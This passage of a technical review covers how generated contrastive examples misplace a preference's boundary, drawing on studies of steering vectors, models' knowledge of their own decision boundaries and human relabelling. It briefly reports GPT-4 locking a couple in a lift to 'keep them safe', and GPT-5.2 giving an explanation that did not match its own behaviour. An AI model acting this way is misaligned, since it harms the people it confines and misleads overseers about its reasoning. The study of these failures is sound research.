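So far, *g* has stood for a label on every request, but developers have only the examples the generator wrote. A model trained on those examples has to generalise to all other requests, so its labels can differ from the person's even if every generated label is right. Of the four faults below, only the first involves a wrong label.

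| Fault | Example | Does relabelling reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | A chat message to the boss has the label "applies", but the person would allow emojis there | Yes |
| Overshoot | The negative counterpart to an email to the boss is an email to a six-year-old nephew | No, because both labels are right |
| Coverage gap | No example is an email to the boss and a friend together | No, because the person never sees such a case |
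| Confounded pair | The email to the boss is about a deadline, and the email to a friend is about a party | No, because both labels are right |

*Overshoot* is a change larger than needed to cross the boundary, which leaves the boundary's position unknown. The pair in the table changes only the recipient, but it is also consistent with a preference that covers clients, the boss's assistant or every colleague. A model could learn from the confounded pair to remove emojis whenever an email mentions a deadline. It would then remove them from a deadline reminder to a friend and leave them in a party invitation to the boss.

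In relabelling, a person labels the generated examples and a developer compares those labels with the generator's. This reveals label errors, provided the person doesn't see the generator's labels first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who reviewed a model's suggested labels chose labels closer to the suggestions, which made the model appear more accurate when their labels were used as the correct answers. For one category, GPT-4's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.28 against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions and 0.82 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's.

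Even careful relabelling doesn't reveal the other three faults. Noticing that every email to a friend is about a party requires comparing examples, but the person labels them one at a time. A developer has to ask about recipients between the boss and the nephew to detect overshoot. Finding coverage gaps requires cases from another source, such as the person's real requests.

Sampling the generator repeatedly is an unreliable way to find the gaps. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of a set of short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved the same way, so the output didn't show that the description had more than one reading. To identify every missing case, a generator would already have to contain much of the information that defines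 the intended boundary, and Gardner and colleagues objected to automating the work for this reason.

### How overall agreement hides boundary errors

Overall agreement can be high even when many labels near the boundary are wrong. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 examples, of which 50 lie near the boundary, and it mislabels 30% of those 50 and none of the rest. That makes 15 errors, so the person agrees with 98.5% of the labels. Someone who checks 100 examples at random will see about five boundary cases and has a one in five chance of finding no errors.

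The average also depends on the mix of examples, which the generator controls. If 20% of the person's real requests were near the boundary, the same generator would mislabel 6% of real requests, four times the rate in its own data. If it wrote only clear cases, as C3PO's instructions require, the person might agree with every label even though no example tested the boundary.

An average error rate can hide large differences between categories. For the scanned pages, Larson and Leach found an average error rate of 10.5%, but the rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, which are often hard to tell from memos. Similarly, in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), classifiers trained on a model's labels kept fairly high accuracy on two datasets but failed systematically on rare classes.

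### Confounded pairs in steering vectors

Steering vectors make confounding unusually easy to see, because building one takes only an average and a subtraction. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Researchers feed in positive and negative examples of a concept, average the numbers for each group, and subtract:

*v* = average of *z*(*x*⁺) − average of *z*(*x*⁻)

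Here *z*(*x*) is the list of numbers for example *x*, and *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the positive and negative examples. Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's internal activity makes its output more like the positive examples.

*v* also includes any other average difference between the groups. Suppose, as a simplification, that features add up inside the model, with *a* as the direction from young to old and *b* as the direction from woman to man. If 90% of the "old" examples describe men but only 10% of the "young" ones do, then *v* = *a* + 0.8*b*, so steering towards "old" also steers strongly towards "man".

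In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steered an image generator with a vector computed from contrasting pairs. When the pairs contrasted young women with old men, the vector changed people's apparent gender along with their age. Ekin and Gandelsman then had a language model write balanced pairs, with "person" on both sides, and computed the vector from only the words "young" and "old". This separated age from gender better, although it isn't clear how much each change contributed. A template can control the difference more strictly. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a language model supplies only a subject, such as "chef", and the template turns it into "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". This works only when a single word expresses the whole concept.

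A steering vector can change unintended features even when the contrasting pairs differ only in the intended one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that changing one feature also changes another if their directions inside the model aren't at right angles. For example, steering models towards positive sentiment has also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. A side effect is therefore a reason to inspect the pairs, but it doesn't prove that they caused it.

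A confounded vector can also pass the most obvious test, which is whether it corrects the model's failures. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that failed to recognise contradictions. One accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They built a steering vector from the difference between a model's successes and failures. But success on these problems nearly always meant answering "contradiction", so the vector mostly captured a preference for that answer. When they applied it only to the kinds of problem the model had been failing, accuracy rose to 100%. When they applied it to problems that a small Llama model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there. A comparable check for the emoji preference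 would use emails to friends, which the model handled correctly before training.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, call the construction of contrasts "a central problem in activation steering". They list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that can enter a vector by accident. Their method contrasts two lists of clues from a guessing game. When the goal is to steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", both lists include "money" and "finance", and only the other clues differ, such as "bonds" on one list and "teller" on the other. GPT-4o writes the lists, and filters discard about three-quarters of the pairs, including any whose lists differ too much in length.

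They compared this method with an older one, which builds its contrasts from multiple-choice questions, by steering a model towards refusal. A judge model scored refusal from 0 to 2:

| Source of the vector | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, but the choice of contrasts affected how far refusal spread to harmless requests, even though both vectors were meant to capture refusal. They also found that a vector built from "treasury" alone worked on sentences that would otherwise have ended in "treasury", but not on those that would have ended in "lender". Averaging the vectors from five such words improved the results, and the averaged vector partly worked on related words they had left out.

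Ordinary training doesn't perform this subtraction, but the model learns from the same differences between examples. This is why the film-review classifier treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review.

### Could shared background knowledge fill in the boundary?

How far the generator and the person disagree depends on how much the generator can infer beyond the sentence. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that rules in ordinary language always leave cases open, even when drafted precisely. A model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or also damage to someone's reputation. Legal systems have precedents and appeals to limit such differences, but the researchers found no comparable safeguards in the training of AI models, so the model's reading goes straight into the training signal. In one of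 their examples, GPT-4, now an old model, had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics while operating a lift during an outbreak of a deadly virus, and it decided to lock a couple inside to keep them safe.

The opposing argument is that people also leave cases open when they give instructions, and others usually understand them. A newly hired assistant who hears the emoji preference will probably leave emojis out of an email to the boss and the company's directors, because they know how offices work. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people with the same knowledge, so they may decide those cases in much the same way.

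In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) provide strong evidence for this view. They asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule, including in cases where the rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one scenario, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor enters either in brand-new shoes or barefoot with filthy feet. Across 32 combinations of scenario and circumstances, the average ratings of four fairly recent models closely tracked the average human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.91. Memorisation can't fully explain the match, because older models also tracked human judgments on cases written after their training data ended.

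Two differences limit what this shows about preferences. The scenarios stated each rule's purpose, but the emoji preference doesn't include the person's reason. Nunes and colleagues also compared models with a group's average, while a preference belongs to one person. The models' answers varied less than people's, so a model can match the average well and still be wrong about many individuals.

Models do less well when they have to guess what someone wants. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. These conditional requirements are the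 most similar to preferences, because a model has to work out when they apply. The models tested are far behind today's, so current figures are probably higher. But the guesses changed between versions. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write it. This suggests that the model was following its own defaults rather than working out what the developer wanted.

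Even a generator with perfect background knowledge can get a boundary wrong, because people who state a preference in the same words may intend different boundaries. Suppose that 70% of the people who would word the emoji preference this way would extend it to chat and 30% wouldn't. A generator given only the sentence does best by labelling chat "applies", which is wrong for 30% of them. In general, if a share *p* would say "applies", the highest possible accuracy on that case is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Background knowledge can supply *p*, but not which group this person belongs to. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often people who say the same thing would draw the boundary differently.

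A study could measure how well a generated boundary matches the intended one by collecting one-sentence preferences from many people and having each person label doubtful cases without seeing a model's answers. A generator and strangers would then predict the labels from the sentences.

| Comparison | If the sentence leaves the boundary open | If shared background fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| People who stated the same preference | They often label doubtful cases differently | They mostly agree |
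| The generator and strangers | Both often mispredict the person's labels | Both predict them well |
| More capable generators | Improvement stops well short of full agreement | Agreement becomes nearly complete |
| Adding the person's reason to the sentence | Predictions improve sharply | Predictions barely change |

A poor result from the generator is hard to interpret without the strangers' predictions. If the strangers predicted the labels well and the generator didn't, the sentence would contain enough information for a human reader, and the problem would be in the generator.

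## Experiments in which the correct boundary is known

Mapping a person's whole intended boundary would mean asking them about every case, and nobody appears to have done this for a preference. In 2025, two groups studied boundaries they could establish without asking a person. One group mapped a model's own boundary by running the model on every possible input. The other used textbook concepts with agreed definitions, such as the haiku.

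### Mapping a model's whole boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to explain their decisions by changing the input. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as likely to develop heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to change for a low rating, and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. The model has in effect written a minimal pair for its own boundary. If its answer is correct, it will give the altered patient a low rating when asked to rate that patient afresh.

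One more run of the model shows whether an edit changes its answer. To show that a smaller edit wouldn't have worked, a researcher needs the model's answer to every closer case, which is impossible for ordinary text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three tasks with few enough cases to list them all:

| Question | Features | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
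| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

A template turned each case into a short English description, and the model answered the question for all of them. The full list of answers defines the model's boundary, even if its answers about house prices are wrong. For every case, the researchers then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would be the opposite, and they looked up the revised case in the list.

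They made this request in two ways. The free version asked only for a revision that would change the answer. The minimal version asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure its size. The measure was Gower's distance:

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here *z* and *z′* are two cases, *p* is the number of features, and rangeₖ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature *k*. The distance is 0 for identical cases and 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature.

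*Validity* is the share of edits that change the model's answer. *Excess distance* is how much farther the edited case is from the original than the nearest case with the opposite answer is, averaged over the valid edits. *Exact match* is the share of all cases for which the model found a nearest case with the opposite answer.

### Edits that go too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, all now well behind the best. The table gives the average validity for all seven and the excess distance for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

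| Task | Validity, free edits | Validity, minimal edits | o3's excess distance, free edits | o3's excess distance, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.14% | 36.30% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

o3's free edits changed its answer every time, but on the heart disease task they overshot by half the span of the data on average. When asked for minimal edits, the models usually made changes too small to alter their answers. Exact matches averaged 2.89% with free edits and 14.9% with minimal ones, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

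If a developer used these edits as contrastive examples and gave each one the opposite label, the free edits would nearly always have the right label but would do little to locate the boundary. The minimal edits would have the wrong label 64% of the time on income and 80% on house prices, judged by the model's own answers.

Excess distances for minimal edits are low partly because only valid edits are counted, and a tiny edit is valid only if the original case was already close to the boundary. Still, on house prices, 40.3% of o3's minimal edits changed its answer and 23.9% were exact matches, so about six in ten of the successful edits were as small as possible.

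The free edits overshot because the models often chose an extreme case. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a house is almost certain to be on the expensive side wherever the boundary is.

### One house in detail

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 70B had put a house above $1.5 million. The house had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. Asked for a free edit that would put it below that price, the model considered 500 square feet, decided that this "might be too extreme", and chose 2,000. It also cut the bathrooms to two and the floors to two. The possible floor areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the range is 9,500, and the distance is

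¼ × (6,000/9,500 + 0/4 + 2/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.41

The smallest change available was to remove 500 square feet, a distance of ¼ × 500/9,500, or about 0.013. Mayne and colleagues don't report where the model's answer would first have changed for this house. If it had first changed at 6,000 square feet, with everything else the same, the necessary distance would be 0.053 and the excess distance about 0.36.

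The edit also changed three features at once, so the pair is confounded as well as too far apart.

In its written reasoning, the model relied on general ideas about what makes houses expensive and did not predict how it would judge the smaller house. Mayne and colleagues found the same in all 30 reasoning traces they reviewed from this model. They then gave it a six-step plan that included proposing at least five edits, predicting its own answer to each, and choosing the smallest edit it predicted would work. With this plan, the model did predict its own answers, but often wrongly. Validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

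### Checks on the result

Several simpler explanations are possible, and Mayne and colleagues tested the main ones, mostly on a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each request to check whether the wording was at fault, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal.

Gower's distance might be an odd way to measure an edit, so Mayne and colleagues tried three other measures, including one based on how similar the two descriptions are in meaning. Free edits were valid 100% of the time under every measure, and minimal edits 12% to 15% of the time. The paper says this test used house prices, but the test's figures for Gower's distance are identical to the paper's main results for income, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

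The model might also have no stable boundary. The researchers wrote the income question in 50 ways and mapped the boundary for each. The model's answers changed only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 versions.

Finally, models might be unable to calculate the distance. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right in all 1,000 trials, so poor arithmetic can't explain its failures. The weakest model was right only 58% of the time, so poor arithmetic may explain some of the failures among weaker models.

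That leaves the explanation in the paper's title, that the models couldn't predict where their own answers would change. Standard training does little to teach this, because it never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation.

### Newer studies of self-knowledge

No one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on 2026 models or a direct rebuttal of it. However, two studies from 2026 report more favourable findings about what models know about themselves.

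*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic request with ordinary text. Ten models judged film reviews, or whether one sentence follows from another, and were then asked to reverse their own judgment by editing the text as little as possible. The largest model in each of two families succeeded in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt, and left most of the text unchanged. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, succeeded on 3% to 6% of film reviews. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average with each doubling in model size.

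Large models therefore seem able to make valid, fairly small edits. But Kalyvas and colleagues couldn't measure excess distance, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would reverse a judgment about a film review. In one of their examples, a sentence about a dull, predictable film that bores its audience becomes one about an engaging, enjoyable and surprising film. The two sentences share much of their wording, but a mixed review would probably be much closer to the boundary. The task also requires little self-knowledge, since almost any competent reader will call the second film good.

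Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For the two largest models, between 44% and 61% of the changes fell inside those passages. Some of the other changes may have been harmless or necessary for grammar, but each is a possible second difference between the two texts. When the prompt first asked for the words that mattered, the changes were usually smaller and more often inside the marked passages, but they didn't reverse the judgment more reliably. With Qwen 2.5 72B on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%, while with Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 82% to 89%. The study used old models, so it doesn't show how well current ones would do.

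The other study has the same lead author as the house-price experiment and used newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The observer was another model. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without it, and the score was

(*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without)

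where *A* is the observer's accuracy. If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the score would be 8/30, or 27%. The 18 models tested, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own boundaries that outsiders lack.

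That knowledge is far from complete. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the principle it had stated did not describe its boundary.

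The altered cases in this study came from existing data, not from the models, so the results don't show whether a 2026 model could place an edit just across its own boundary. A model could correctly identify which features affect its decisions and still change them too much or too little.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied whether models that can state a rule can also apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. It then had to complete the third line of a poem so that it rhymed with the first, which ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

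In the argument behind the test, an interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways, so a short exam can rule out all the common misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that does this a *keystone*. If models misinterpret concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

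They used the definition of a concept as its keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then measured how often it failed at three uses of the concept:

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
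|---|---|---|
| Classifying: is this an example of the concept? | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Generating: write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing: change something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rates use two different scales. A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to give guessing a rate of 1. They didn't rescale the other two rates, because random text would almost never be a valid haiku. Because of the doubling, classification has the highest published rate even though it has the lowest share of wrong answers. The proceedings version of their paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, which appears to be a mistake, because the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.

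Editing is the task closest to writing contrastive examples. The model starts from an existing text or game and has to produce a version on a specified side of the concept's boundary. In game theory, it changed a game's payoffs to make the game meet a definition or stop meeting it. In psychology, it added one line of dialogue to a Reddit post to make a bias clearly present or clearly absent. The classification task only tests whether a model can label an example that someone else wrote, and the generation task involves no second example to contrast with the first. However, the editing task did not require small changes, so it can reveal wrong labels but not overshoot.

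The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Averaging the seven models' results within each subject, with classification converted to plain error rates, gives a more varied picture:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary technique | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychology | 35% | 16% | 29% |

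Game theory has by far the highest generation error. Its prompts often added demands unrelated to understanding the concept, such as making every number in a payoff table different, so some of those failures may come from having to meet several constraints at once. In psychology, models wrote examples of biases more reliably than they classified other people's posts, possibly because a model can choose a blatant example to write, while a real post may be borderline. The samples are small, with about 11 generated examples per model in psychology, and the classification labels came from a majority vote among three experts.

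Mancoridis and colleagues also had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept and then judge their own work in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for the small reasoning model o3-mini.

### Objections and later tests

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes three objections to the study. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. The study didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. Doubling the error rate makes the results look worse than they are. The post also mistakenly halves the generating and editing rates, which were never doubled.

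The lack of a human comparison seriously weakens the claim that models fail in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the point about definitions by also requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept. This improved the models' later answers only modestly. The human comparison matters less for contrastive examples, because a wrong label in the training data does the same damage whether or not a person would have made the same mistake.

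As with the house-price experiment, no one appears to have rerun this one directly on 2026 models, but two related studies come close. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-judgment test to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models scored 0.89 on examples they had written as valid but only 0.67 on examples they had written as invalid. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is one half, so they contradicted themselves on about 5% of their valid examples and 16% of their invalid ones. The average is again about 11%, but the concepts and most of the models were different, so the match doesn't rule out improvement.

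The difference between valid and invalid examples matters for preferences because the invalid examples show where a preference stops. The gap varied between models. GPT-5 scored 0.91 on its invalid examples and GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, while Mistral Large scored −0.44, which is worse than chance. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a separate test on medical cases, the more consistent models more often repeated mistakes that doctors had identified.

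Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They added five further tasks for each puzzle:

1. Write the rule as a program.
2. Decide which of five new pairs follow the rule.
3. Invent a new pair that follows it.
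4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work out a possible starting grid from a finished one.

For each puzzle, a program that implements the rule checks the answers, so no judge model is involved. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles but completed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. The models completed all five tasks on 1% to 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote.

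Much of this drop could come from having to pass five tests. A model that passed each one 85% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues report a baseline of this kind. They also found that models often contradicted their own rule after writing it correctly as a program, the failure Mancoridis and colleagues had described. Chance also affected which puzzles a model completed. GPT-5.4 completed all five tasks on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were completed in both. Most of the models also had little time to reason, so these scores may be below what they can do.

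### Do these results carry over to preferences?

Neither of the 2025 experiments involved a boundary that a person intended. The house-price study tested whether a model could find its own boundary, and failure at that is only weak evidence that a model would fail to find a person's. Models learn far more about people than about their own behaviour, so predicting a person may be easier for them than predicting themselves.

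The trade-off between validity and minimality carries over better, because it follows from not knowing where a boundary is, whoever the boundary belongs to. Suppose the boundary lies at an unknown distance *θ* from the original example, and the generator makes an edit of size *t*. Then

validity = P(*θ* < *t*)

and the overshoot of a valid edit is *t* − *θ*. A larger *t* makes the edit more likely to cross the boundary and also makes it overshoot further. If *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an edit of size 0.95 is valid 95% of the time but overshoots by 0.475 on average. An edit of size 0.1 overshoots by only 0.05 but is valid only 10% of the time. A generator can avoid the trade-off only by learning more about *θ*.

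For the emoji preference, a generator that has to be sure of its negative label, as in C3PO, can write an email to a landlord. If it has to stay close to the boundary, it might write an email to both the boss and a friend, and its label would be a guess.

We don't know how severe the trade-off would be for preferences. The figures of 0.42 and 0.50 come from numerical data, where a model can jump to extreme values. Email recipients have no maximum value, and no formula gives the distance between a boss and a landlord.

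The concept studies have a different limitation. The definition of a haiku settles almost every case, so a model that fails has misapplied a rule it already had. A one-sentence preference leaves more cases open, and a model can guess wrong about what the person wanted in those cases. Failure rates for textbook concepts leave out this major source of error. They may also overstate how often a model would misapply a preference, since leaving emojis out of an email is much easier than constructing a game with a particular equilibrium.

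Even if a generator can explain a preference correctly in its own words, that alone doesn't show that its examples are correct. In the 2025 tests, models that had defined a concept correctly still got 40% of their edits wrong. The rate is probably much lower for a current model writing about emails.

Even the grid puzzles can be interpreted in more than one way. In one of them, the demonstrations use grids of three rows and three columns, and the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. Researchers had already written two programs that fit every demonstration. One kept to grids of that size, while the other extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Beger and colleagues preferred programs that stay close to the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that a pair they count as wrong may follow another rule that fits equally well. A puzzle's designers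 can settle which rule is correct by choosing a program, but only the person who stated a preference can settle what it covers.

Researchers could adapt the house-price design to do this. With eight recipients, four media and five subjects, the emoji preference would have 160 cases, few enough for one person to label them all. A generator that had seen only the sentence could then edit cases to cross the person's boundary, and the person's labels would show how often it succeeded. Measuring overshoot would also require the person to say which changes they consider small. Without labels for every case, researchers can still ask people to relabel the edited texts.

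## Studies in which people check generated examples

People who relabel generated examples agree with the labels most often when a written rule settles each case. The best recent result comes from *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed pairs of cases that differ in a single piece of evidence to train a model to recognise which evidence could change a decision. GPT-5.4 wrote most of the edits that produced these pairs, and three people then checked a random sample.

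### Edited evidence under a written rule

An application might succeed only if the applicant is resident and employed. The evidence can leave each of these conditions satisfied, not satisfied or unknown. In cases like this, GPT-5.4 changed one piece of evidence at a time, for instance by reversing it, weakening it or replacing it with a different fact. A model then judged the state of the affected condition from all the evidence, without being told the purpose of the edit, and code combined the conditions into a decision. This produced 6,913 pairs of original and edited cases, based on older datasets of contracts and eligibility rules.

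C3PO chooses a label first and then generates text to match it, so a text that doesn't cross the boundary gets the wrong label. In this study, a model labels each edit after it is written, so an edit that doesn't cross the boundary can still be labelled correctly. Of the 978 edits to evidence in the test set, 495 left the condition unchanged. Labelling afterwards avoids the trade-off between making edits valid and keeping them small, but only if the labelling model places the boundary correctly.

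The three reviewers independently examined 400 pairs and then settled their disagreements. They saw the rule, both versions of the case and the original labels, which they had to accept as correct. They didn't see the new labels, and they learned what kind of edit GPT-5.4 had attempted only after judging the condition.

| What the reviewers checked | Pairs that passed, of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
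| The edited evidence concerns the stated condition | 400 | 100% |
| The edit did what it was meant to do | 389 | 97.25% |
| The label of the edited condition is right | 363 | 90.75% |
| The final decision is right | 385 | 96.25% |

A decision can be right even when one condition is labeled wrongly, because another condition may already settle it. If a rule requires both a job and residency, an applicant without a job is rejected whether or not they are resident, so a wrong residency label doesn't change the decision. When a rule requires only one of several conditions, any one that is satisfied also settles the decision.

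Zhang and colleagues computed the decisions from the reviewers' condition labels, using the same formula as before, so every wrong decision must come from a wrong condition. There were 37 wrong conditions and 15 wrong decisions, so 22 of the wrong conditions left the decision unchanged.

Final labels can hide misreadings of a preference in the same way. The emoji preference applies only to emails to the boss. Suppose a generator wrongly counts chat as email and writes ten chat messages, nine to friends and one to the boss. It correctly labels the nine "does not apply", because a friend isn't the boss, and wrongly labels the tenth "applies". Someone who checks only the final labels will find one error in ten, although the generator misread the medium every time.

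The 90.75% is therefore a better guide than the 96.25% to how often the generated data contains a misreading. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 88% and 93%. Zhang and colleagues corrected the errors they found before running their experiments, so these figures don't describe the final data. If they corrected only the pairs in the sample, and the rest had the same error rate, about 600 wrong condition labels would remain.

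### Earlier comparisons with human-written edits

By 2022, models could match crowd workers, at least on average, at editing examples to change their labels. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to edit pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). GPT-3 replaced one phrase at a time in the first sentence. Simple filters removed faulty edits, including some that relied on negation words, and a second model kept only the edits that, by its predictions, had moved towards the new label.

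Three crowd workers then labelled each pair in a random sample of 510 without seeing the original sentence. The majority chose the intended label for 83.14% of the pairs, compared with 82.55% for the human-written edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The 83.14% measures GPT-3 and the filters together, since the workers never saw the edits that the filters removed.

Similar averages hid different strengths:

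| Intended change | GPT-3 with filters | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Follows to contradicts | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Neutral to contradicts | 76.2% | 86.1% |
| Follows to neutral | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| Contradicts to neutral | 75.8% | 73.4% |
| Neutral to follows | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| Contradicts to follows | 92.4% | 82.3% |

GPT-3 did worse than people only when it had to write a contradiction. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the label changed at all, which shows what label the failed attempts received. When the second sentence originally followed from the first, about 19% of the attempted contradictions came out neutral. When the pair was originally neutral, about 24% stayed neutral. For example, if "two children are eating" is changed to "two children are in a park", the new sentence doesn't contradict the claim that they are eating.

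People usually wrote contradictions with simple edits such as adding "not". These edits nearly always get the right label, so high label accuracy can be a sign of crude examples.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, saw the same drift towards neutral in the chat versions of Llama 2. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 on four kinds of task, and they judged its edits mostly by whether adding them to a small training set improved a smaller model. The edits helped most on tasks that GPT-3.5 itself did well. It classified about 93% of film reviews correctly, and its edits raised the smaller models' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. On its worst dataset, where the task is to name the relation between two things in a sentence, it scored 22% and its edits lowered the smaller models' scores by about 4 points.

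People then inspected 100 of the edits about relations. One common fault was a good sentence with a reversed label. For example, GPT-3.5 changed a flight that "departs from an airport" into one that "arrives at" an airport, but the new label described the flight as the destination and the airport as the thing travelling there. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose abstract relations, such as "origin", as the new label, so some kinds of contrast were rare in the data.

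The link between a generator's skill at a task and the usefulness of its edits supports Gardner and colleagues' objection that a generator must already be able to do the task. But this is only a correlation across eight datasets, and performance on tasks that are hard for the generator may also be hard to improve with any extra data. Larger models didn't clearly write better edits. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters in Llama 2 made little difference, while the versions trained on instructions and human feedback gave better results on film reviews.

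The newer results from Zhang and colleagues and from *BLiMP-RO* are much better than those from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date. However, the tasks differ too much for the percentages to measure progress.

### Wrong labels in training and in testing

A high error rate doesn't always make generated data worse for training. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) used older models to make contrasting pairs of pictures. A language model replaced one noun in a caption, for example changing a child with a remote to a child with a toy. An image generator then drew both versions, keeping everything else as similar as it could.

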